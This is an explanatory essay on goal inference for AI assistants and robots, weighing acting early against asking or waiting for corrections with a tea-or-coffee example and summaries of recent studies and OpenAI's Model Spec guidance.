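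The second study had 28 participants, who wrapped gifts at a table while a robot arm worked on other boxes. Here the robot needed to infer the person's goal to stay out of the way. If a person seems to be reaching for one of two boxes on the left, the robot can start on a box on the right without knowing which one the person will take. People spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often than with predict-then-act, but the results for completion time were mixed. Getting out of the way sooner does not necessarily finish the whole job sooner, since the total time also depends on how fast the person wraps.

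### Why people may prefer slower help

The recordings from the grasping study suggest one reason why faster help was not more popular. Some of the people who liked hindsight optimization changed how they steered, letting the robot do most of the moving and only nudging it towards the right object. One of them never steered along one of the three axes in any trial with that system, because the robot's help on that axis always moved the arm towards all the objects.

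People who preferred blending often gave commands that opposed the robot's actions. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal from the start, and the person's commands sometimes opposed those actions too. This conflict was therefore about how to reach the object. A more accurate belief about the goal would not have removed it, but a better model of how that person likes to approach an object might have. The robot's cost function in this study was very simple. It included only the distance to the grip and a penalty for overriding the user, and did not account for collisions.

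Unfamiliarity probably contributed too. One participant disliked the faster system at first but came to prefer it slightly. Another learned to work faster with it but still disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own. Each person made only three recorded grasps with each system, after a short training session, so the study cannot show whether most people would have come to like it with more practice.

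If users dislike early help even when it is useful, the assistant should subtract that dislike from the value of the help. Starting the kettle early is worth 1 to the patient tea or coffee drinker. If the assistant touching the kettle unasked bothers that user by more than 1, it should leave the kettle alone, even though hot water is useful for either drink. Javdani and colleagues propose changing the robot's objective in this way once more detailed studies have found what people object to. Other research on trust and control gives designers more evidence than the ratings of 10 roboticists.

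### How much greedy help can lose

Hindsight optimization is greedy, meaning it chooses the best next action without planning what to learn. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli) works out how much a greedy assistant can lose compared with one that knows the goal from the start. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller account, with experiments.

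Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal problems are POMDPs in which the assistant can see everything except what the user wants. Finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. But the proof relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and Fern et al. call such cases pathological. Real users who pursue a goal competently usually reveal it through their actions.

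They therefore also study a narrower kind of problem, in which the assistant makes an offer before each of the user's actions. The user accepts any offer that suits the goal, gaining 1 from it, and ignores any other offer without losing anything. Solving this problem exactly is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule comes close to the best possible result. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far, and makes the offer that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities.

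Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited half of it or more, the refusal rules out the goals it suited. If the offer suited less than half, the user's alternative action also suited less than half, because otherwise the assistant would have offered it, so seeing that action rules out more than half. A goal with an initial probability of P can therefore lead to at most log₂(1/P) refusals. With 1,024 equally probable goals, the user will refuse at most ten offers, however long the task is. The expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the initial belief in bits. In some problems no assistant can keep the expected number below half of log₂ of the number of goals, which limits how much a cleverer method could improve on the rule.

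If tea and coffee are equally probable, the limit is one refusal. This guarantee covers offers that the user can ignore, such as a suggested shortcut, and holds only if the user always recognises a good offer. It does not apply to the original drinks example, where serving the wrong drink loses 5 and a third of the user's steps suit the wrong drink, so one refusal would not rule out tea.

A game in which 12 computer science students fetched objects from a grid of 49 squares comes close to these conditions. Each square had four doors, and the assistant could open one before each move. A wrong guess made no extra work for the player, who would have had to open a door anyway. The assistant reduced the number of actions players needed by 51% to 55%, depending on how it estimated the effort involved. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved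 78%. It could not have saved 100% because players always opened the first door themselves.

Fern and colleagues also tested a cooking game with eight recipes, again with 12 students. The assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, and players could not ignore what it did. The researchers did not let it pour, because pouring is irreversible. They compared two versions, both of which weighted the costs by the belief. The first assumed, like hindsight optimization, that the assistant would know the goal after its next action and help optimally from then on. It tended to wait until one recipe was much more probable than the rest, and it saved 54% of the players' actions. The second assumed that the assistant would help only once and the player would do the rest. It acted sooner and saved 64%. The difference fits the arithmetic of the drinks example, in which the assistant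 waits too long because it expects to know the goal at the next step. An assistant that treats each moment as its last chance to help has no reason to wait, and most early actions in this game did little harm.

Planning further ahead added little. In simulations of the door game, the most thorough search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game it made no significant difference.

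An assistant also learns about the user's goal when the user ignores its offers. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 recorded requests to open or save a file on a computer with 226 folders, and simulated a user who accepted any suggested folder that shortened the route. With an earlier program, which made three suggestions and did not revise them, the user needed 1.37 clicks on average. Revising the suggestions after every click reduced the average to 1.34. Considering every folder, including ones the user had never opened, reduced it to 1.32, and doing both reduced it to 1.23.

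### A building game with 10^400 goals

All of these methods work through a list of goals one by one. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a game with far too many goals to list. A person builds a house from a plan in a simplified version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier work on assistance games had used fewer than 20 goals. If all the houses were equally probable, the limit on refusals would be about 1,300, which is no help in a grid with only 1,100 positions. But much of the work is the same for many houses. An assistant can dig out the foundation while knowing very little about the plan, though it needs to know a great deal to add the final decorations.

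The assistant earns 1 point for each block it correctly places or removes and loses 1 for each wrong one. If it considers each block on its own, it should act when its probability of being right is above 1/2. With PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The best of several PPO variants built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on that prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward.

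AssistanceZero separates these two tasks. One part of a neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program then simulates sequences of moves by both players and scores them by their average reward under the predicted plan. The simulated person reacts to the assistant's moves, and the network updates its prediction after each reaction, so the search, unlike hindsight optimization, can score a move higher for what the person's response would reveal. Most of this work happens during training. When the researchers switched off the search afterwards and used only the trained network, the assistant did just as well.

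Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained more like today's language models. The first learned from thousands of simulated building sessions to predict the person's next action, and acted only when it was highly confident, much as in predict-then-act. To make the second, the researchers trained the first further to imitate an expert human helper. All three assistants worked with the same simulated person.

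| Assistant | Person's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | - |
| Predicts the person's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The three assistants differ in more than how readily they act, so the table does not isolate the effect of helping early. It does show that a person may get very little help from an assistant that waits until it can predict the next move.

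After a practice round, people built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high, for example, a person could remove one block and it would remove the other extra blocks.

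In this study, the assistant that acted early was also the more popular of the two AI helpers, possibly because it controlled its own character in the game. People never had to fight it for control, as some did with the shared robot arm. Mistakes were also easy to undo.

The assistant's training depends on a realistic simulated person. In five minutes, real people finished 42% of a house, while simulated builders trained only to maximise the reward finished at least 96%. A builder trained to imitate recordings of five people was better at predicting what a person would do next, but finished only 17%. A builder that combined imitation with search finished 44%, and training with builders of this kind generally produced the best assistants.

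There is no proof that AssistanceZero finds the best strategy. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), designing a learning method with such a guarantee had been an open problem, and computing the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same outcome. The paper proposes learning methods for communication games, a class of assistance games.

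## When should an assistant ask instead of acting?

Asking the user a question gives the assistant an observation but takes some of the user's time and attention. In the drinks example, a truthful answer lets the assistant serve the right drink, which is worth 10. If the interruption subtracts 1, asking is worth 9. Serving the most likely drink immediately is worth 15p - 5, where p is the probability that the user wants it. The two are equal when p is 14/15, or about 0.933, so the assistant should ask when p is lower than that and serve when it is higher.

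| Lead | Belief in the leading drink | Value of serving now | Value of a truthful answer, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 8.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 9.12 | 0.88 |

With this penalty for asking, the assistant should ask straight away, because the penalty is the same later and every step of watching adds c. Watching first is better only if the penalty for asking is more than 4.8 for the patient user, or 6 for the one in a hurry.

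The limit of 0.933 is higher than the 0.8 that applied when the assistant only had to decide whether the user wanted tea, because a wrong guess now loses more. Serving tea to a user who didn't want it lost 5 compared with serving nothing. Serving the wrong drink here loses 15, because the user gets -5 instead of the 10 from the right drink.

Answers can also be wrong. If one answer in ten is mistaken or misheard, an assistant that follows the answer serves the right drink 90% of the time, and asking is worth 8.5 - 1 = 7.5. Asking is then better than acting only when the belief is below 0.833. Missing answers are less harmful, because the assistant can tell that it has learned nothing and fall back on what it believed before. If the user doesn't answer one question in five, the limit drops only to 0.917.

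### Acting first and being corrected

So far the assistant's choice has been final. Often the user can put it right, by saying "no, coffee" or by moving the robot's arm. A correction costs something too, including the wasted drink, the extra wait and the effort of complaining. Call that total k, and call the cost of a question q. If every mistake gets corrected, acting first is worth 10 - (1 - p)k and asking is worth 10 - q. The assistant should act first whenever

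(1 - p) × k < q

At a belief of 0.5, with k = 1.5 and q = 1, the left side is 0.75, so the assistant should pour one of the drinks without asking. Pouring is worth 9.25, while asking is worth 9. A user who corrects the assistant tells it as much as one who answers a question, and half the users never need to correct it.

The rule is sensitive to mistakes that nobody corrects. A user who is served the wrong drink and says nothing loses the full 15. With the same k and q, asking becomes the better plan if more than one mistake in 27 goes uncorrected.

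The case for asking is also stronger when there are more possible goals. With ten equally probable drinks, the first guess is wrong nine times in ten. Even if the user then names the right one, the expected penalty for correction is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. If the user only says "no", the assistant needs 4.5 corrections on average, for a total penalty of 6.75. An open question would identify the drink for a penalty of 1.

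### Asking until the uncertainty is low

In a common design, the assistant asks questions until its uncertainty, usually measured by entropy, falls below a fixed level. This ignores what the assistant would do with the answers. Suppose it knows that the user wants one of four equally likely kinds of tea, but the kitchen has only one kind. Its uncertainty is two bits, which two yes-or-no questions would remove. Both questions would be wasted, because the answers wouldn't change which tea the assistant makes.

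The same fixed level can also make the assistant stop asking too soon. If tea has a probability of 0.96 and coffee 0.04, the uncertainty is only 0.24 bits, so an assistant with the level set at half a bit would pour the tea without asking. But if pouring the wrong drink can't be undone and loses 50, a truthful answer is worth 0.04 × 60 = 2.4, well above the 1 that the assistant loses by asking.

### REVOIR

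In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a program that compares asking with acting for requests in ordinary language. One request in their tests is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The user might mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough.

REVOIR represents each possible intent as a sentence. A language model writes five of these sentences and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as the probabilities of the five intents. The researchers had the model state scores instead of using the probabilities it assigns to text, because those probabilities often shift with irrelevant details such as typos and length.

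The model then proposes five questions. For each question and each hypothesis about the user's intent, it generates the reply a user with that intent would give, updates the belief, drafts the answer it would give next, and scores the draft against the possible intents. The value of asking is the average score minus a penalty for long messages. REVOIR asks its best question only if the value of asking it exceeds the value of answering now. The user and the assistant each have a word limit, and messages within it incur no penalty. Beyond the limit, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

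When the user can reply to a bad answer, REVOIR adds a term to the value of answering now for what the assistant could gain by trying again after a correction. It assumes the chance of a correction is 1 minus the weight of the leading hypothesis, which is the 1 - p in the drinks rule.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the program on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. A second language model, given the intended meaning, played the user, and a judge model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the highest word limits. ReAct is a standard way of prompting a model to alternate written reasoning with actions.

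| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Same program, valuing questions by information gain | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Asking until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answering without asking | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

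The scores are close together. A model given the correct answer and asked only to rephrase it scored 0.619, so there was little room to improve on not asking. The differences in effort are much larger. Once users could correct the answers, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections combined than the number of questions it had needed before, while the other three methods that asked questions needed more. With the tightest word limits, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0 per conversation, but corrections brought the total to 2.2.

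With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the two methods that aim for low uncertainty scored nearly as well as REVOIR when answers were final, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. ReAct asked few questions and scored lower. At any reasoning effort above "low" it asked very few, and its scores did not rise steadily with effort. The researchers conclude that ReAct used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to consult the user.

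Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was an exception. When allowed more than minimal reasoning, it did better by answering at once than with any of the interactive methods, because it covered several meanings in one reply. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions and mentioned a fifth. The judge did not mark answers down for length. In the kitchen, this would mean serving both drinks, which is a good plan if the second cup takes almost no extra effort.

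The household test used ADAPT, a simulation with more than 230 objects in which an assistant cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. When its instructions included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained in earlier research specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, whereas the other assistants could ask along the way, so the comparison, if anything, understates REVOIR's advantage.

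The program's benefit from corrections depends on users noticing mistakes, and these users were all simulated. To compare their judgments with people's, nine annotators read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted ten of the 18 answers it rejected. The researchers also found six cases where the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore let more mistakes pass than the simulated one did, so acting first may be riskier than the results suggest.

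REVOIR handled inattentive users better. The researchers had the simulated user dismiss a fifth of the clarifying exchanges with replies like "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's own model of the user did not anticipate. It still scored highest of the methods when answers were final. But even with the tightest word limits, it used about four times as many tokens as ReAct.

### Planning several questions ahead

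REVOIR follows a myopic rule, which values each question as if it were the last. Suppose there are eight equally probable drinks, and each yes-or-no question halves the list but lowers the total value by 1. Serving a drink at random is worth -3.13, so serving nothing is better. After one question, four drinks remain and serving nothing is still best, so a myopic assistant never asks the first question. But three questions would identify the right drink, and serving it is worth 10, for a total of 10 - 3 = 7.

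Information gain avoids this problem because the first question scores one bit even though its answer does not yet change the action. Using this measure can therefore help a short-sighted assistant ask enough questions, even though it also makes assistants ask too many.

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a longer lookahead. Its program, CUP, has to find the film or product a user wants among 300 candidates within five turns. A language model proposes questions with several possible answers, and before each turn a search program tries out sequences of questions and replies. The search program adds 1 point for a right recommendation, subtracts 0.5 for a wrong one and 0.1 for each turn, and adds a small bonus for information. Removing one part at a time shows how much each part contributed to the share of users who got the right item.

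| Version | Beauty products | Fashion | Home goods | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen at random | 53.4% | 50.6% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Information gain, one step ahead | 65.2% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Several steps ahead, no information gain | 72.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| Both | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |

Looking further ahead improved on information gain alone by 13 to 18 percentage points. CUP also stops asking when its uncertainty falls below a fixed level, apparently without the waste that such a rule caused in the methods compared with REVOIR. The task probably explains this, because each candidate calls for a different recommendation and all wrong recommendations are equally bad, so nearly all information about the target is relevant to the choice. As in the other study, a language model simulated the users.

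*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people in a version of Battleship adapted for two partners. The captain, who sees only part of an 8 by 8 board, either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of the spotter, who sees the whole board. Some of the 42 human players alternated between questions and shots, while others gathered information before firing at all. Pairs that asked more questions tended to aim better, though keener players may simply have both asked more and aimed better. Human spotters answered correctly 92.5% of the time, so a captain should not treat any answer as certain.

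The researchers gave language models a simple procedure for playing captain. The program samples many boards that fit the observations so far and picks the question with the highest expected information, usually one where yes and no are about equally likely. It then multiplies the expected chance of a hit after the answer by a discount γ between 0 and 1, and asks if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now. At γ = 1, the captain would ask whenever the answer was expected to improve the next shot at all, and a lower γ requires a larger expected improvement.

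Without the procedure, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's were ones whose answers the model could already have worked out. The procedure almost eliminated such questions. It also raised Llama-4-Scout's win rate from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, at about a hundredth of GPT-5's cost. These models are old now, but the comparison shows how much a weak model gained from explicitly calculating what to ask and when to stop. Part of the gain came from better aim, because the procedure also chose the shots.

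### Asking the user or checking the world

An assistant should not ask the user for information it can look up. If a traveller asks to move to a later flight, only the traveller knows what "later" means, but the assistant can find the ticket number in the airline's system. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service conversations by where the missing information was. In 89.1% of the steps it was in the world, for example in records or company policy, and in 10.9% it was with the user.

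Their program, PROUR, writes several interpretations of the user's goal and predicts the agent's next action under each. It then divides its total uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

H(average prediction) = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each interpretation

Here H is entropy. If one interpretation leads to serving tea and an equally likely one to serving coffee, the disagreement is one bit and the rest is zero, so the program asks the user. If the user clearly wants tea but it is equally likely to be in either of two cupboards, the disagreement is zero and the rest is one bit, so the program looks in the cupboards. If both parts are small, it acts. If both are large, it asks the user first, because what it needs to look up may depend on the goal.

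PROUR measures disagreement about actions rather than goals, so it would not ask which of four teas the user wanted if there were only one box. But it still uses fixed cut-offs, so it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

With the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, PROUR completed 28.2% of the tasks, compared with 17.4% for the agent alone, and took fewer steps. A version that could only ask the user completed 25.2%, and one that could only check the world completed 22.9%. Checking alone did much worse than full PROUR on retail tasks (15.7% against 27.0%) and slightly better on airline tasks (30.0% against 29.3%), but there were only 50 airline tasks, so that small difference means little. With PROUR, a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 37.1% to 48.2%. When Li and colleagues varied how often PROUR could assess its uncertainty, success peaked at 16 assessments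 per task and then declined slightly.

### Asking by acting

A robot can also act so that the user's next move reveals their goal. Tea and coffee both need hot water, so watching a user fill the kettle doesn't tell the robot which drink they want. If the robot fills it, the user's next useful step is to reach for the tea or the coffee. The robot then gets its evidence sooner and has also done a necessary job.

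*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) defines critical decision points as situations in which different goals would lead the person to do different things next. In the study, a robot takes turns cooking with a partner who knows which of 30 recipes they are making. The robot looks four moves ahead for sequences that suit many recipes and leave the partner with a choice that will help reveal the right one. Hindsight optimization also favours actions shared by several goals, but it never chooses actions in order to learn the goal.

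In simulation, a meal took an average of 18.7 steps without mistakes. The robot and its partner needed 0.7 extra steps with this method, compared with 7.0 when the robot sought information more directly and 11.0 when it updated its belief and helped with the most likely recipe. The information-seeking robot tended to take actions that were too specific, and in one trial it fetched an onion when its partner was making a smoothie. Probing by action saves the user from having to answer a question, but a badly chosen action leaves someone with work to undo.

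The simulated partners followed fixed recipes and never changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, in two meals with one of the researchers as the partner. It took one extra step in one meal and three in the other, while the alternatives took between seven and ten. Two meals with a partner who knew the method don't show whether ordinary users would make such revealing moves or would mind being steered towards them.

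### What the timing of a correction reveals

When a user corrects an assistant, the timing of the correction is evidence of what the user wants. For example, a robot arm might be moving along a shelf, past the coffee and towards the tea. A user who wants coffee might have a 60% chance of stopping the arm just after it passes the coffee, while a user who wants tea might have a 10% chance. If the assistant initially thought the two goals equally likely, a stop at that point raises its probability that the user wants coffee from 50% to about 86%, even before the user pushes the arm in any direction.

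Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on recordings of 120 people supervising a robot that put shaped blocks into coloured holes. The robot sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could correct it by moving its gripper by hand. They made 3,585 corrections. The researchers trained a model on these data to estimate how likely a person was to intervene at each moment, given the robot's path and a possible goal. They then used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each goal was, given when the person actually intervened.

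Timing helped when the correction had only just begun. For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, combining timing with where the person gripped the robot and which way they first moved it gave a more accurate belief than timing alone or position and direction alone. When the latest corrections were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than position and direction alone, though by then the gripper was usually close to the goal. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people released the gripper almost exactly where they wanted it.

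Many people waited until the robot had nearly finished before stepping in. An assistant that acts first and relies on corrections should therefore not take early silence as strong evidence that it has guessed right. Late corrections also raise k, since most of the wrong action has already happened. The model of when people step in was more accurate when it used several features of the robot's motion than when it used only the path's efficiency, which is the feature a Boltzmann model of the user would suggest. Wang and colleagues worked from recordings and have not yet built the method into a robot that responds as the correction starts.

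### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its published set of rules for how its models should behave. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included an instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. This instruction was a guideline, the kind of rule that context can most easily override.

The October 2025 version ties the decision to ask more closely to the model's next action. It tells the assistant to consider which of its actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals", and to ask questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). This is close to a value-of-information test, because the assistant doesn't need to ask if it would take the same action under every plausible intent.

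OpenAI leans towards having agents proceed. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The drinks rule supports both parts of this instruction. Interrupting a long task makes q large, and keeping side effects small and reversible makes k small, so together they widen the range of beliefs at which the agent should go ahead.

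OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec at least twice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that covers, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list an October update with clearer guidance on human intent and oversight. The words "as appropriate" in the 2025 rule leave the model to estimate how much a question would bother the user and how likely the user is to catch a mistake.

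## What if more evidence would never settle the goal, or would settle it wrongly?

Waiting makes sense only if it helps the assistant identify the user's true goal. If everything the user does fits tea and coffee equally well, the assistant's belief stays at 0.5, and each step of waiting subtracts c from the 2.5 it could get by guessing at once.

Waiting may still be worthwhile if the user's steps will soon become informative. Once they do, the best stopping rule is worth 5.2 for the patient user and 4 for the hurried one. The assistant should therefore wait through up to five uninformative steps for the patient user, because (5.2 - 2.5)/0.5 = 5.4, but only one for the hurried user. If it cannot tell when the steps will become informative, it has to estimate that too.

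### The inference ceiling

Some steps carry evidence, but not enough. Suppose a tea drinker's only sensible next step is to fetch the milk, while a coffee drinker could just as well fetch the milk or a filter. A perfectly reliable tea drinker always fetches the milk and a perfectly reliable coffee drinker does so half the time, so this step doubles the odds on tea. If the assistant's belief in tea was b, it becomes

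2b / (1 + b)

If b was 1/4, the belief rises only to 0.4, and the assistant still makes coffee, even though no step open to the tea drinker would have shown the goal more clearly.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. In their block-building task, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each has one more to place. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out more than 2/3 sure of the second. If the person puts a block on top, the robot adds one at the side, and if the person puts a block at the side, the robot adds one on top. Either way the robot completes the wrong shape, so the person has no move that would correct it.

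The proposed remedy is for the person and the robot to reason about each other. A coffee drinker who knows that the robot is watching can fetch the filter, which no tea drinker would do. A robot that expects this can be certain that a person who fetches the milk instead wants tea, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm first models a person who works as if alone, then a robot that interprets that person literally, then a person who chooses steps with that robot in mind, and finally a robot that interprets this second person.

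They prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible result, but only for tasks they call action-separable, in which every goal has its own signalling step and signalling takes the user no extra effort. The proof would not hold if the filter were in a distant cupboard, or if the best signal for coffee were also the best signal for a third drink. It also assumes a perfectly rational user. They tested the method only on the block task, with no human participants.

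The method depends on users actually signalling. Suppose again that the initial probability that the user wants tea is 1/4. An assistant that interprets steps literally always makes coffee, so it is right 75% of the time but never for a tea drinker. An assistant that looks for signals is right for every tea drinker, but if coffee drinkers choose between milk and filter at random, it is right only 62.5% of the time. It does better than the literal assistant if more than a third of coffee drinkers deliberately fetch the filter and the rest choose at random. If the assistant can't count on that many coffee drinkers signalling, it can ask the user which drink they want.

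### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose the user wants cocoa, which is not on the assistant's list of possible goals, and 60% of their steps look like tea-making and 40% like coffee-making. After 25 steps, the typical count is 15 to 10, and the assistant is 97% sure the user wants tea. After 100 steps, the typical odds are about a million to one in favor of tea.

The confidence is misplaced because Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with one another. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general result of this kind. When the truth is not among the hypotheses, belief concentrates near the ones with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. This divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the observations, on average, than the truth would. For the cocoa drinker, it is 0.014 bits per step for tea and 0.214 for coffee, and the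 0.2-bit difference means the odds on tea double every five steps on average.

Chance alone can also make the assistant confident. If the cocoa drinker's steps favoured neither drink, there would still be a 69% chance that one drink led by at least three after 25 steps, and the assistant would then be at least 89% sure that drink was the goal.

An assistant that waits for a lead of two has an expected value of 5.2 with the patient user. With the 60% cocoa drinker it gets -6.9, because it always serves the wrong drink and takes 3.8 steps on average to do so. A higher threshold only delays the mistake, since the lead keeps growing.

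Leaving some probability for other goals helps. The table shows the probability the assistant gives to tea when the person is a typical cocoa drinker, in three cases. In the first, the assistant considers only tea and coffee. In the second, it also gives cocoa a starting probability of 10% and knows how cocoa drinkers behave. In the third, it gives that 10% to a vague "something else", under which both kinds of step are equally likely.

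| Steps watched | Tea and coffee only | With cocoa | With "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.584 |
| 25 | 0.970 | 0.761 | 0.832 |
| 100 | Almost 1 | 0.630 | 0.927 |

The assistant's belief that the person wants tea eventually falls, though very slowly, if cocoa is on its list of possible goals. If the list has "something else" instead, that belief keeps rising, because the goal of making tea still predicts the cocoa drinker's steps better than a coin toss does.

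If serving the wrong drink loses 50, the assistant should serve only when its belief in a drink is above 0.833. After 25 steps, the assistant that considers only tea and coffee would serve tea, and the other two would not serve anything. Before taking an irreversible action, an assistant therefore needs both a high probability and some reason to think that its list of goals includes the true one.

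### Checking whether any goal fits

One test is whether the leading goal explains the user's behaviour well, not just better than the other goals the assistant has considered. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, simulated a robot arm programmed with two possible targets while its user steered towards a third. The probability the robot assigned to one of the two quickly rose to 1, although neither explained the movement well. A system that gave help in proportion to that probability would have taken all control away from the user.

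Their method instead estimates β, the user's reliability, separately for each goal. It compares the path so far with the optimal path to that goal. The less the user's path falls short of the optimum per unit of time, the higher β is. If β is low even for the most probable goal, the robot returns full control to the user. It can then ask for demonstrations of the new task and add it to its list.

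In a study with 11 people using the simulated arm, this system did about as well as ordinary blending when the goal was on the list. When the goal was not on the list, people using the system made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending, and did about as well as with no help. After five demonstrations of each new task, the system reduced the effort those tasks took.

The test is less useful for the cocoa drinker, who looks like a slightly careless tea drinker. The cocoa drinker takes tea steps 60% of the time and a real tea drinker two thirds of the time, so the assistant would have to watch about 200 steps before the gap was twice its standard error. Zurek and colleagues note that the opposite error is also possible, since a very clumsy user pursuing a known goal may seem to be doing something new. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot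 Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a similar estimate of β to learn what a person wants from a robot arm. Its method is meant to spread belief evenly over the hypotheses when none of them explains the person's input. This avoids false confidence, but the assistant cannot tell from a low β whether the list of hypotheses or the model of the user is wrong.

### Adding goals during the task

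Several recent systems use a language model to extend the list of possible goals as the task goes on. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that proposes new goals after each round of conversation and removes those that no longer seem likely or relevant. The system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines a cook's words and actions, and asks a question only when the uncertainty seems to justify interrupting.

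*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model suggests many goals in parallel, and the system groups those that mean the same thing. It stops collecting suggestions when goals suggested only once make up at most 5% of the total. This indicates that further suggestions would add few new goals, but not that the user's goal is already on the list. If the user's commands point away from every listed goal, the robot stops helping and the language model uses this as feedback for its next list. The system also caps its belief in any one goal at 0.95. It starts helping when that belief exceeds 0.8, and even then the robot's own command makes up only a tenth of the movement.

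Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 people. With its help, participants succeeded about as often and as quickly as when they steered without help, but they spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred it to the alternatives, which included CASPER, an earlier system that commits to a single goal and carries out the task by itself. Participants said CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

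### Evidence that the assistant creates

An assistant's own actions can make a wrong belief harder to correct. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners whose actions affect what they observe. It shows that a learner's belief eventually concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit the evidence its own mix of actions produces. Because the belief also determines the next action, the learner may settle on one action or keep switching forever.

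A robot can also make the simpler mistake of treating its own movements as the user's. Some systems save computation by inferring the goal from only the arm's starting and current positions. This works when only the user moves the arm. But suppose the user's first step favours tea, putting the robot's belief in tea at 0.667, and the arm then makes four movements towards the tea by itself. If the robot counts each movement as another step by the user, its belief rises to 0.97 without any further input from the user. This would happen with one in three coffee drinkers, the share whose first step favours tea.

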